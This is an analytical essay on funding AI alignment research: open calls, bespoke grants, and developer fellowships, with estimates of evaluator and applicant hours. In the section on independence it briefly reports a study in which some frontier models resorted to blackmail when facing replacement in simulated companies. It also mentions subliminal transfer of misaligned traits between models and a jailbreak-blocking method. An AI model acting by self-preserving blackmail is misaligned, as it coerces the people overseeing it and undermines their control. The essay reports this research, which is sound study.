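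Staff departures are one plausible explanation. In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that works on the theory of how AI models learn, started a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They later renamed it Resolution. Irving leads it, and at least two other members of its founding team came from AISI. The people leaving had read the applications, so a second round would have needed replacements for them, as well as new sponsors for perhaps another hundred applicants.

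But AISI hasn't linked the two events, and money could also explain the decision. The first round used up what the partners had contributed, and AISI would have had to ask them for more before anyone could judge the results. It might also have decided that managing 60 new projects was enough for one year.

Later funding shows that the field treats open calls and bespoke grants very differently. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's total for 60 teams. Both funded alignment research and involved some of the same people.

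In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue for bringing many lines of research into a single organization. They think researchers make faster progress when they talk regularly, and that separate groups sharing ideas every six months would get only a few chances to learn from each other before superintelligence arrives. This is a reasonable objection to dividing money among 60 teams, most of which may rarely meet. But they also want smaller organizations to grow, and say that Resolution may itself make grants to others. They don't plan to recruit early-career people who need a lot of mentoring, so somebody else will have to fund them, and an open call is one of the more obvious ways to do it.

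### Schmidt Sciences' calls to academics

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of the Alignment Project's partners and also runs its own calls. Its first AI safety program funded 27 grants, mainly to academics, totaling $10 million (about $370,000 each on average). The foundation evidently doesn't see contributing to someone else's call as a complete substitute for choosing projects itself.

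The foundation's second call, in 2026, was much more ambitious, and two large grants could cost as much as the entire first program. Researchers anywhere could ask for up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years, according to a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The foundation also offered computing power, help from software engineers and credits for frontier models.

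The larger tier may take evaluators less time per dollar granted, but it favors established groups that can put together a project of that size. AISI tried to avoid this by accepting teams of one or two people and setting its minimum grant at £50,000.

Schmidt Sciences' deadline was May 17, 2026. A researcher who skipped it because AISI had promised a summer round would then have found that there wasn't one. Proposals take weeks to write, and applicants often plan jobs around them, so a call that funders can't reliably repeat is worth less to applicants than the money on offer suggests.

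It is too early to say much about what either funder's grants have produced. Most Alignment Project grants were to last about a year, so many of the projects are probably still running, and neither funder seems to have published an assessment of its grantees' work. AISI requires a final report from every team and will check it against the agreed outcomes. If it publishes those reports, outsiders can examine the results of an open call project by project.

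## Grant and fellowship programs run by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, employ many of the people best qualified to judge an alignment proposal, an advantage that foundations lack. The companies can offer applicants computing power and advice as well as money. But their researchers have their own work to do, and both companies have a commercial interest in what outsiders study. They have tried ordinary grants, paid fellowships and donations to a call for proposals run by another organization, and these take up very different amounts of their researchers' time.

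### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. That December it launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, to fund outside work on the same problem. Schmidt reportedly provided at least half of the money. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

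OpenAI was particularly interested in interpretability, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a powerful model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI advised applicants to keep the main application short and link to any longer material. Winners had to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. They didn't get individual mentors, but OpenAI invited them to a shared Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. It also hoped to give students their computing money directly, so that their universities couldn't decide how to spend it.

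OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50, according to a University of Virginia news release by Courtney Clayton. That is one in 54, less than half the success rate of the FTX Future Fund's open call. If OpenAI gave out the full $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. Yu Meng, a computer scientist at Virginia, received that amount to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labeled data.

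OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how it reviewed the proposals or how long the review took. At ten minutes per proposal, reading them all would have taken 450 hours. The superalignment team had about 25 members near its end, so that would have been about 18 hours each if they had split the reading equally. A team could manage that in four weeks, and the quarterly emails would have added little work.

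Ten minutes isn't long to judge whether a proposal is among the best 2 percent, though, especially when the applicant is new to the field. Even if reviewers had correctly rejected four-fifths of the proposals on a first reading, 540 would have remained for 50 grants. OpenAI's simple form and its appeal to newcomers made it harder to choose well.

The quick decisions didn't necessarily mean that research started quickly. Meng had not yet begun his project when the University of Virginia announced his grant in September 2024, nine months after the launch. University paperwork or the academic calendar may explain the gap.

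### After the superalignment team

By then, the team behind the grants no longer existed. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and moved its work into other research teams. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept that promise. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, who had also helped set up the grants, had already left, according to Fortune. In August, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained.

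OpenAI seems to have honored the grants it had awarded. Oxford's engineering department announced one in November 2024, six months after the team ended (University of Oxford, *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). The proposal centered on a research agenda by Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student who planned to use interpretability to study how language models reason. His supervisors included Philip Torr, an established professor of computer vision. The grant illustrates how an open call can find work that few grantmakers would otherwise have known about, such as a student's research agenda.

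Some of the money also supported people working on other subjects. One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of technical questions relevant to AI policy, listed a Superalignment grant among their sources of support.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have run a second round. It had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but there is no sign that it did so, and it hasn't explained why. The announcement didn't promise further rounds of the main grants, so OpenAI may always have intended to award them only once. Still, the loss of the team is the obvious explanation. That loss must also have made the existing grants less valuable, because recipients had expected contact with researchers who had since left. Two people who worked on Fast Grants, Leike and Collin Burns, later appeared on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its own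 fellowship.

A government funder can lose key staff too, as AISI did. But evaluating grants is a side job for a developer's research team, and the company can reorganize that team for reasons unrelated to the grants.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its fellowship in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company concluded that it could advance its own safety priorities by helping technical people into the field. Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career people and wanted each to be first or joint first author of a research paper.

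The program now lasts four months and runs several times a year. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to an early 2026 posting by Anthropic. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting benefits, office space or the mentor's time.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety workers, handles the applications and interviews. Candidates provide references, take technical tests, and then discuss research with an interviewer. They don't need a doctorate or published papers, but they must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada. Those who get in hear mentors pitch projects, choose one, and develop it with that mentor.

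Anthropic doesn't appear to publish the number of applicants, so we can't compare its success rate with that of Fast Grants. It does publish results, but the figures cover different groups of fellows. In an early 2026 posting, Anthropic said that over 80 percent of fellows in "previous cohorts" produced papers. In later wording, which the University of Chicago reproduces on its fellowships page, Anthropic attributed the figure to a single earlier cohort. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) identifies that cohort as the first. Most recently, in its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

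| Result | Fellows covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% produced papers | First cohort | Rumage |
| Over 65% published work | All fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic, call for January 2027 |
| Over 40% received a full-time job offer | Unspecified previous cohorts | Anthropic, early 2026 posting |
| 25–50% received a full-time job offer | Previous cohorts | Rumage |
| Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Past cohorts | Anthropic, call for January 2027 |

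Recent fellows have had less time to finish their papers, and publishing is a stricter test than producing a draft, so the drop from 80 to 65 percent doesn't show that the program has got worse. But it might also be harder to provide good projects for 50 people than for a dozen. The job figures are easier to reconcile, because some fellows presumably turned down their offers.

The total of 200 may also include people who weren't doing safety research. By September 2026 the program had five tracks, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised it to students. The tracks on machine learning systems and reinforcement learning could easily involve making models more capable, work that FLI had excluded from its 2015 competition.

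The research itself is better evidence than these percentages. In a project on "subliminal learning", fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data, but only if the two models shared a base model. This is a useful warning for developers, who often train new models on the output of old ones.

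Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. An academic with a foundation grant could have had the same idea, but would have found it much harder to get a developer to use it. Anthropic itself chose these projects as its best, so they don't show what a typical fellow achieves.

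### Selecting people instead of plans

Reviewers for the Alignment Project had to judge a research plan, a budget and a team. Applicants for Anthropic's fellowship don't have a plan yet, so evaluators only have to decide whether each person would be good at research. They can give everyone the same technical tests and don't need a specialist for every research topic. A strong candidate can join any of several projects.

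Because a mentor supplies the initial idea, a fellow can't easily continue an old line of research under a new title, which largely removes the problem of relabelling. Applicants can still exaggerate their interest in safety, and they have reason to, since the fellowship pays well and often leads to a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the industry. An interviewer may find a false motive harder to detect than an irrelevant project.

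Mistakes also waste less time and money. If a fellow turns out to be a poor researcher, the fellowship ends after four months, whereas a university grant may run for two years. A mentor can notice in the third week that an experiment is failing and suggest a different one, months before a foundation would usually check in.

The fellowship requires a lot of mentoring. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours, but if a mentor spends four hours a week with each fellow, that is nearly 70 hours per fellow over four months. For 200 fellows, it is almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of one person's working time. Even at one hour a week, the total would be 3,400 hours, several times the 450 hours needed to give every Fast Grants proposal a ten-minute reading. The fellowship's proposal review is much shorter, but the program probably needs more evaluator hours per person funded when mentoring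 is included.

However, mentors get something back for their time, because fellows work on projects that the mentors wanted done. A foundation's staff get no such help from investigating a grant. The fellowship also helps Anthropic hire. By the end of it, the company has seen four months of each fellow's research, which must be more informative than a few days of interviews. Since more than a third of past fellows joined the company, some of the mentoring replaces time that its staff would have spent on hiring.

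Foundations can't directly copy the fellowships that AI developers run, because most of them don't have researchers on staff who need collaborators. They can pay another organization to run a fellowship, as Coefficient has done with MATS, but the fellowship still needs mentors.

The supply of mentors also limits how fast a fellowship can grow. Anthropic's early 2026 posting named 15 of its potential mentors. OpenAI could have doubled the number of Fast Grants by adding another $10 million and funding applications further down its ranking, with hardly any more reading. To double a cohort of fellows, Anthropic has to find more senior researchers or give each one more people to supervise. Fellowships therefore replace the shortage of good grantmakers with a shortage of good mentors if the two are equally scarce.

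### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI adopted the fellowship model in 2026. Its pilot Safety Fellowship began on September 14 and runs until February 5, 2027, so there are no results yet. OpenAI offers fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors, and expects each to produce substantial work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published the cohort size or number of applicants.

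Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. That is 12 weeks, three times as long as it had allowed for Fast Grants. Selecting people can be slow even without a detailed plan to review, because references and interviews take time. OpenAI may also have had to match applicants with mentors.

The subject matter had also changed. Fast Grants concerned AI systems smarter than people, while the fellowship covers existing and future systems. Its priority areas include ethics, privacy, severe misuse, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. These are reasonable subjects, but someone who entered the field in 2023 to work on what was then OpenAI's most urgent problem might have found, less than three years later, that the company was seeking applicants for different work.

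OpenAI uses Constellation for the fellows' workspace and directs questions about applications to a Constellation address. This presumably saves both developers some administration. Constellation also has its own fellowship, Astra, so one organization has a part in several of the main routes into the field. Astra pays $8,400 a month, about half of Anthropic's rate, with a similar computing budget and help with visas. Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work in AI safety, at many different organizations. Some would surely have found such jobs anyway, but the figure suggests that a fellowship not run by a developer can lead to a career in safety.

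### Paying for another funder's call

The third option, adding money to another funder's call, takes almost none of a developer's research time. When OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, AISI had already written and publicized the call and done most of the judging. The money would pay for about a dozen projects of average size.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of vetted projects that can go ahead. This is believable because experts had already reviewed the proposals by the time AISI named OpenAI as a partner. Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner, helped OpenAI administer the grant.

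Outsiders can't fully confirm this, because AISI didn't say in its announcement which partner paid for which project. This is less certain for Anthropic, which joined at the launch. Partners could score full applications, so Anthropic could have affected the results, though there is no public evidence that it did. AISI also didn't say how much Anthropic contributed.

In explaining why it donated, OpenAI argued that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no special advantage in many other kinds. It said independent teams can pursue theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", and that some of that work would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI was acknowledging that its own priorities would leave gaps, and if it is right, a fellowship in which staff propose the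 projects is a poor way to fill them.

A donation to a public funder creates a different kind of dependence. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI is now a major donor to its alignment grants. Nothing suggests that the money has affected the tests. But if AISI wants to run another round of this size, it will have a reason to stay on good terms with a company it is supposed to examine critically. This is less of a worry because AISI has many other partners.

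Developers also pool money through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. Many of these projects measure dangerous abilities, such as whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or help with tasks that could cause large-scale harm. This work suits developer funding because developers need such measurements for their own safety decisions. Pooling should make it harder for one company to steer the money toward itself, but it wouldn't stop the industry from neglecting a subject that all its members disliked.

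### Hiring, topics and independence

Fellows at Anthropic work on questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". This has clear benefits, because the company knows which safety problems come up when it trains and releases models, and newcomers learn from people who work on those problems every day. But a developer's priorities differ from the field's. Muehlhauser's list of gaps included treaty verification and crisis communication between rival companies, and a researcher at an AI company has no particular reason to suggest either to a fellow.

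It is well documented that some fellows go on to work at Anthropic. The company's early 2026 posting listed interest in a full-time job there among the signs that someone would be a good fit, so the program partly selects for people who want to stay. Whether this is bad depends on what they would otherwise have done. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows to do safety work elsewhere, but doesn't give a number. Anyone who thinks safety research at Anthropic is among the most valuable work available will see the hiring as a success, but it leaves fewer promising candidates for a foundation that can't find enough founders or independent evaluators.

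There is also evidence for the worry that developers' programs don't last. Fast Grants ended after one round, and most of the people who designed it left. Researchers who build a career around one company's money are taking a risk, and a graduate student would be sensible to have a second funder in mind.

The evidence that developers keep fellows away from awkward topics is much weaker. One group of fellows tested 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's. Anthropic promotes this study as an example of what fellows do, so it doesn't forbid them from publishing unfavorable findings about AI models.

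But a result that embarrasses every developer is easier to publish than one that embarrasses only the company paying for it. A harder test would be a fellow who wanted to study whether Anthropic's safety policy is too weak, or whether the company should stop training more powerful models. The published papers don't show how often this happens, because ideas that mentors decide not to pitch leave no public record. These questions would most naturally come up in the economics and policy track.

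Fellows might also censor themselves, since someone with perhaps a one-in-three chance of a job at Anthropic has an obvious reason not to spend four months criticizing it. This is plausible, but Anthropic's published figures neither support nor refute it. An outside survey of former fellows, including those who didn't get offers, would be a cheap way to find out.

Similar incentives apply to policy research. OpenAI's open call for policy ideas drew more than 400 responses, and the company offered $1 million in funding plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value and encourage researchers to use its products. Recipients will study questions such as how AI can broaden economic opportunity, and governments may adopt some of their proposals. A researcher funded by OpenAI could find it awkward to recommend rules that would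 cost the company money.

OpenAI's fellowship has drawn the most pointed criticism, with the implication that it was public relations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced it a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's safety record. Besides the superalignment team, OpenAI had dissolved a team on readiness for human-level AI in October 2024 and another on alignment in February 2026.

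The timing is poor evidence for that, since OpenAI must have started arranging mentors and a workspace well before the article appeared. The Next Web made a better point, that the fellowship keeps outside researchers separate from the company and doesn't rebuild its own safety teams. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI itself says developers have the advantage in research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, so a fellowship without internal access can't replace that work.

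Working outside the company helps Anthropic's fellows stay independent. They also rely mainly on open-source and publicly available models, so other researchers can repeat their experiments, and another funder could in principle pay for the same work. Researchers most need another funder when no developer wants to pay for work on their questions.

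## Whether an open call saves evaluator effort

Funders have published application numbers for several of these calls, but not the hours they spent on them. A rough estimate is still possible, because evaluator hours are the sum of four parts:

H = D + N·e + M·f + K·g

D is the time it takes to design the call. N is the number of EOIs, M the number of full proposals and K the number of grants. Evaluators spend e hours on each EOI, f hours on each full proposal and g hours on each grant.

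### The Alignment Project as a worked example

AISI received a little over 800 EOIs, shortlisted 101 applicants and made 60 awards. The hours below are assumptions, not AISI's own figures.

| Part of the work | Number | Assumed hours each | Total hours | Rise in H if the assumed hours double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the call | 1 | 500 | 500 | 18% |
| Reading EOIs | 800 | 0.5 | 400 | 14% |
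| Judging full proposals | 101 | 10 | 1,010 | 36% |
| Setting up and following grants | 60 | 15 | 900 | 32% |

On these assumptions, the call took 2,810 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. That is 47 hours per award, or 104 hours for each £1 million of the £27 million available.

Reading the EOIs is the smallest part of the work. If 1,600 teams had applied and AISI had still shortlisted 101, the total work would have risen by only 14 percent. Doubling the shortlist and the awards instead would have raised it by 68 percent. A call with a short first stage can therefore handle many more weak applications with little extra work, but not many more good ones.

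Suppose a grantmaker spends 300 hours finding, shaping and investigating a £3 million bespoke grant. That is more than six times as many hours per award as the open call takes, but slightly fewer hours per £1 million, at 100.

Grant size can decide this comparison. If AISI's average award had been £900,000 instead of £450,000 for the same evaluation work, the call would have taken 52 hours per £1 million, far fewer than the bespoke grant. If the bespoke grant had been for £1 million, it would have taken 300 hours per £1 million. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would come to less than 20 hours per $1 million even if staff had spent 3,000 hours on it.

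### Which assumptions matter most

The hours per full proposal matter most, and ten hours is probably too low. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people involved in four funding schemes at two British research councils for *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. A reviewer typically spent five hours on an application, so two reviewers would use all ten hours and leave none for a panel. In an older survey of biomedical reviewers, *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, more than a quarter of respondents took ten hours or more per proposal, including panel meetings.

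The ten hours also have to cover the time of AISI's research sponsors. If the sponsor, reviewers and panel together spent 25 hours on each full proposal, the total would be 4,325 hours, or 160 per £1 million. Pollitt and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers spent four to six days on each proposal in the European Union's Horizon 2020 program. At 40 hours per full proposal, the Alignment Project would have taken 5,840 hours, or 216 per £1 million.

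Fifteen hours also seems barely enough to manage each grant. An hour-long call every month for a year would take twelve of them, leaving three for the contract, the payments and the final report. In a fellowship, mentoring would make managing grants take more time than all the other parts of the work.

The time spent designing a call matters less. Open Philanthropy's guide to 21 research areas might have taken 800 hours, which would add only 11 percent here. A funder that repeats a call can also reuse much of the design work, though neither AISI nor Coefficient appears to have done so yet.

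The least certain number is the 300 hours for a bespoke grant, since funders don't report that either. Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025. If each worked 1,800 hours that year, the team's 200 or so grants took an average of 27 hours each, or 34 hours per $1 million. This estimate leaves out managers, operations staff and the people who approve grants, and the 200 grants include quick renewals and grants from the 2025 call. Still, 300 hours is probably more accurate for a difficult new grant than for a typical one.

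At 300 hours each, 60 bespoke grants would take 18,000 hours, more than six times as long as the Alignment Project's open call. At 27 hours each, they would take 1,620 hours, less than the call took. So an open call very likely saves time compared with seeking out 60 unfamiliar teams, but may well not compared with renewing grants to 60 familiar ones.

### How many applications each award takes

The number of applications per award varies a lot between calls. A dash marks a figure that doesn't appear to be public.

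| Call | Applications | Given closer review | Awards | Applications per award | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | About 300 | About 75 | 37 | 8 | About $180,000 |
| FLI, 2018 | 181 | — | 10 | 18 | $200,000 |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Over 1,700 | About 340 | 69 | 25 | $380,000 |
| OpenAI's Fast Grants, 2023–24 | 2,700 | — | 50 | 54 | $200,000 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | 13 | £450,000 |
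| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | — | 42 | 16 | About $42,000 |

Coefficient's two calls and Anthropic's fellowship are missing because their application numbers aren't public.

At half an hour per application, the first reading would take about four hours per award in FLI's 2015 competition and 27 hours in OpenAI's. Screening was probably the largest part of the work for OpenAI's evaluators, so extra applications can take substantial evaluator time in some calls.

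ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's program, funds projects ranging from screwworm control to organ donation, and AI safety is a small part of it. The 39 grants listed on Astral Codex Ten total about $1.6 million. At 47 evaluator hours per grant, as in the worked example, they would take about 1,100 hours per $1 million, ten times as many as a call with larger grants.

Alexander relied on volunteers to examine the shortlist. About 100 more people offered to help, but he didn't call on them because no proposal clearly matched their expertise. Even with the volunteers he used, he couldn't evaluate every promising idea in enough depth. The volunteers for AI included Jake Mendel of Open Philanthropy's technical team, so volunteers can reduce a funder's payroll without reducing the demand on the few people who can judge this work.

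A much smaller call in 2026 offered $50,000 to $150,000 in total for research on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from people. One researcher ran it and received over 100 applications. On a first reading, the researcher judged about 75 percent of them not promising, 15 percent promising and 10 percent very promising. If other specialists can dismiss three-quarters of applications this quickly, a brief first stage makes sense. But nobody checked whether the rejected projects would have done badly, and FLI's first round in 2015 nearly lost several fundable ones.

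### How much reviewers agree

A quick decision isn't much use if a different reviewer would have made the opposite one. Pier, Brauer and colleagues tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) by recreating the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Their 43 reviewers scored and critiqued applications from the same group of 25. Pier and colleagues found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the critiques, and concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

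According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer gave worse scores to applications with more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how much they lowered the score for those weaknesses.

Meeting as a panel made reviewers agree more with each other but brought them no closer to what another panel would have decided. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. AISI, like most funders, used only one panel, so there is no way to tell how many of the 60 winners a second panel would have chosen.

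However, Pier's sample included only applications that NIH eventually funded, and agreement is hard to detect when all the applications are fairly good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. Estimates of agreement were low and sometimes zero among the best applications, but 0.37 or 0.43 across all 72, depending on the statistical method. In a separate experiment, though, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreement was still low.

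Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues have since done a much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), analyzing 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews they collected from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, meaning that 18 to 29 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Averaging all the reviews of an application raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable tendencies, so replacing or retraining a few reviewers wouldn't reduce it much. Reviewers required to examine an application in depth disagreed roughly 6 percent less than others.

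More reviewers do help, and a standard formula gives the amount. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This gives a rough measure of how well a funder chooses. If proposal quality and reviewer errors both follow bell curves, a funder that picks the proposals with the highest average scores gets a fraction √R of the improvement over random choice that perfect reviewers would achieve. The table assumes r = 0.25, five hours per review and a shortlist of 101.

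| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability (R) | Share of the possible improvement (√R) | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 505 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 71% | 1,515 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 79% | 2,525 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 87% | 4,545 |

Going from one reviewer to three takes about 1,000 hours and improves the choice a lot. Going from five to nine takes about 2,000 hours and improves it by only eight percentage points, although researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Three to five reviewers seems sensible for grants of this size, and fewer for very small ones.

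All of this assumes that reviewers' agreement reflects real quality. They may share blind spots. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that found peer review to be at best a weak predictor of future research performance.

Judgments about bespoke grants may be just as unreliable, but usually only one person investigates each grant, so there is no second judgment to compare. The investigator learns far more about the applicant than someone who spends five hours reading a proposal, which could raise the reliability of a single judgment above 0.25. Funders could find out by occasionally having two people investigate the same grant separately.

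### The time applicants spend

Applicants do most of the work in a grant competition. Pollitt and colleagues estimated that applying, reviewing and deciding cost 13 percent of the value of the grants. Applicants bore 89 percent of that cost, reviewers 7 percent and panelists 4 percent. The estimate leaves out the funders' running costs, and only 11 percent of the people they contacted responded.

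*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013), the classic study of applicants' time, surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical research scheme in 2012 and analyzed responses from 285 people with 632 proposals. Proposals took an average of 34 working days, with new ones taking 38 and resubmissions 28. For all 3,727 proposals, that came to about 550 working years and A$66 million in salaries, equal to 14 percent of the funding agency's budget. The agency funded 21 percent of the proposals it reviewed.

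In one study, researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. When researchers submitted several proposals, their own rankings of them showed no agreement with the funding decisions. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) reported a similar result from 195 American astronomers and psychologists, whose average proposal took 116 hours of the lead investigator's time and 55 of a co-investigator's. Neither study was an experiment, and stronger researchers may write faster, which would hide any benefit of extra work.

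Herbert and colleagues estimated that an EOI stage would save 124 working years if an EOI took a quarter of the time of a full proposal and the stage eliminated 30 percent of applicants. This estimate assumes that work on the EOI counts toward the full proposal. If it were all extra work for the applicants who got through, the saving would fall to about 28 years. An EOI stage saves much more when it eliminates most applicants, as it did in the Alignment Project.

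Suppose that each EOI for the Alignment Project took two working days to write and each full proposal another ten. Applicants would have spent 2,610 days, or nearly 20,000 hours, about seven times the evaluators' 2,810 hours. More than half of the applicants' time would have gone into EOIs, because so many teams wrote one. The total comes to 326 hours per award, whereas a typical Coefficient investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. If all 800 teams had written full proposals, the total would have been 60,000 hours.

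An open call thus moves a lot of work from the funder to the field. This is a bad trade if the applicants are the same alignment researchers the funder wants to support, and a better one if they are economists or mathematicians new to the subject. In the survey by Pollitt and colleagues, 80 percent of applicants said applying had improved their thinking at least somewhat, and 85 percent said it had helped them find collaborators. But nearly half of those who commented on the benefits in their own words saw none apart from the chance of funding.

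### Why competition wastes effort

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) uses the economics of contests to explain why this waste grows as funding becomes scarcer. In the model, each researcher has a project of some scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal is more likely to be funded but takes more time away from research. Strong proposals are easier to write for better ideas. The funder sees only the proposals and funds the strongest.

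Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly, researchers care only about the science, and the funder can support one project in ten. Researchers whose projects fall below the top tenth don't apply. A researcher right at the cutoff has to put so much effort into the proposal that it cancels out the value of the project, because otherwise a researcher just below the cutoff would find it worthwhile to compete. Everyone above the cutoff has to write an equally strong proposal, but their better ideas let them do it with less effort.

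As the funder supports fewer projects, the cutoff rises until almost every funded project is worth about as much as the one at the cutoff, and the effort of winning uses up nearly all of that value. In the extreme case, where many applicants compete for a single award, science is no better off than if the funder had kept its money.

Reviewers make mistakes, and in the model this helps, because researchers have less reason to perfect an excellent proposal if reviewers can't distinguish it from a very good one. But if researchers also want a grant for prestige or promotion, they work harder on their proposals without improving the selection, and the program can do more harm than good to science.

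Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit their numbers to data, and they left out reviewers' and administrators' time, so we can't use their model to estimate how much of the Alignment Project's value its applicants used up. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and a funder that supports one applicant in 54 should worry about it more than a funder that supports one in eight.

One idea is to hold a lottery among all the proposals that pass a quality bar, which would give applicants less reason to polish them. Another is to let program officers scout for promising researchers, which is roughly how bespoke grants work.

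In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants' effort depends on the size of the prize and the number of winners, so a shorter form doesn't reduce it. They give two examples. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, but it didn't meaningfully reduce applicants' total workload, and the divisions later dropped it. Australia's medical research agency halved the length of its applications in 2014, and researchers spent more time on them.

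A smaller Australian scheme had better results. In *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants reported spending an average of about seven days on a short proposal, and they received a decision within six to eight weeks. But its typical grants were only A$60,000 to A$75,000, so applicants had less reason to work hard on their proposals. Open Philanthropy's 300-word EOI was shorter than any of these applications, and a strict word limit must at least limit polishing somewhat. It is unknown whether its applicants really spent only an hour or two.

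### AI-written applications

Writing a proposal used to take enough work to discourage people with little chance of winning. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes grant proposals among 50 examples of such barriers. If AI means applying takes almost no effort, the number of applications could rise a lot without any increase in good projects.

The European Research Council's 2027 grants for early-career scientists drew 7,710 applications for a planned 373 awards, about 60 percent more applications than the year before. Fewer than 5 percent of applicants will succeed, down from about 12 percent in 2025. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026) suggests AI as a possible cause but notes that the council also widened eligibility to include people up to ten years past their doctorate. Either change could explain much of the rise. No AI safety funder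 seems to have published figures that would separate AI's effect on application numbers from that of growing interest in the field.

In the worked example, doubling the number of EOIs added 14 percent to the evaluators' work, assuming they could still dismiss a weak one in half an hour. If AI makes weak EOIs look competent, so that each takes an hour, doubling the number adds 43 percent. If evaluators also shortlist twice as many because they can't tell which are good, the increase is 79 percent. Losing an easy way to spot weak applications would therefore add more work than the extra volume alone.

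Some funders have responded by using AI themselves. In 2026 CRANE, a British cybersecurity funder, used AI to reject half the applications to one call before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, CRANE agreed to look at all the applications again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026), so it presumably lost any hours it had saved.

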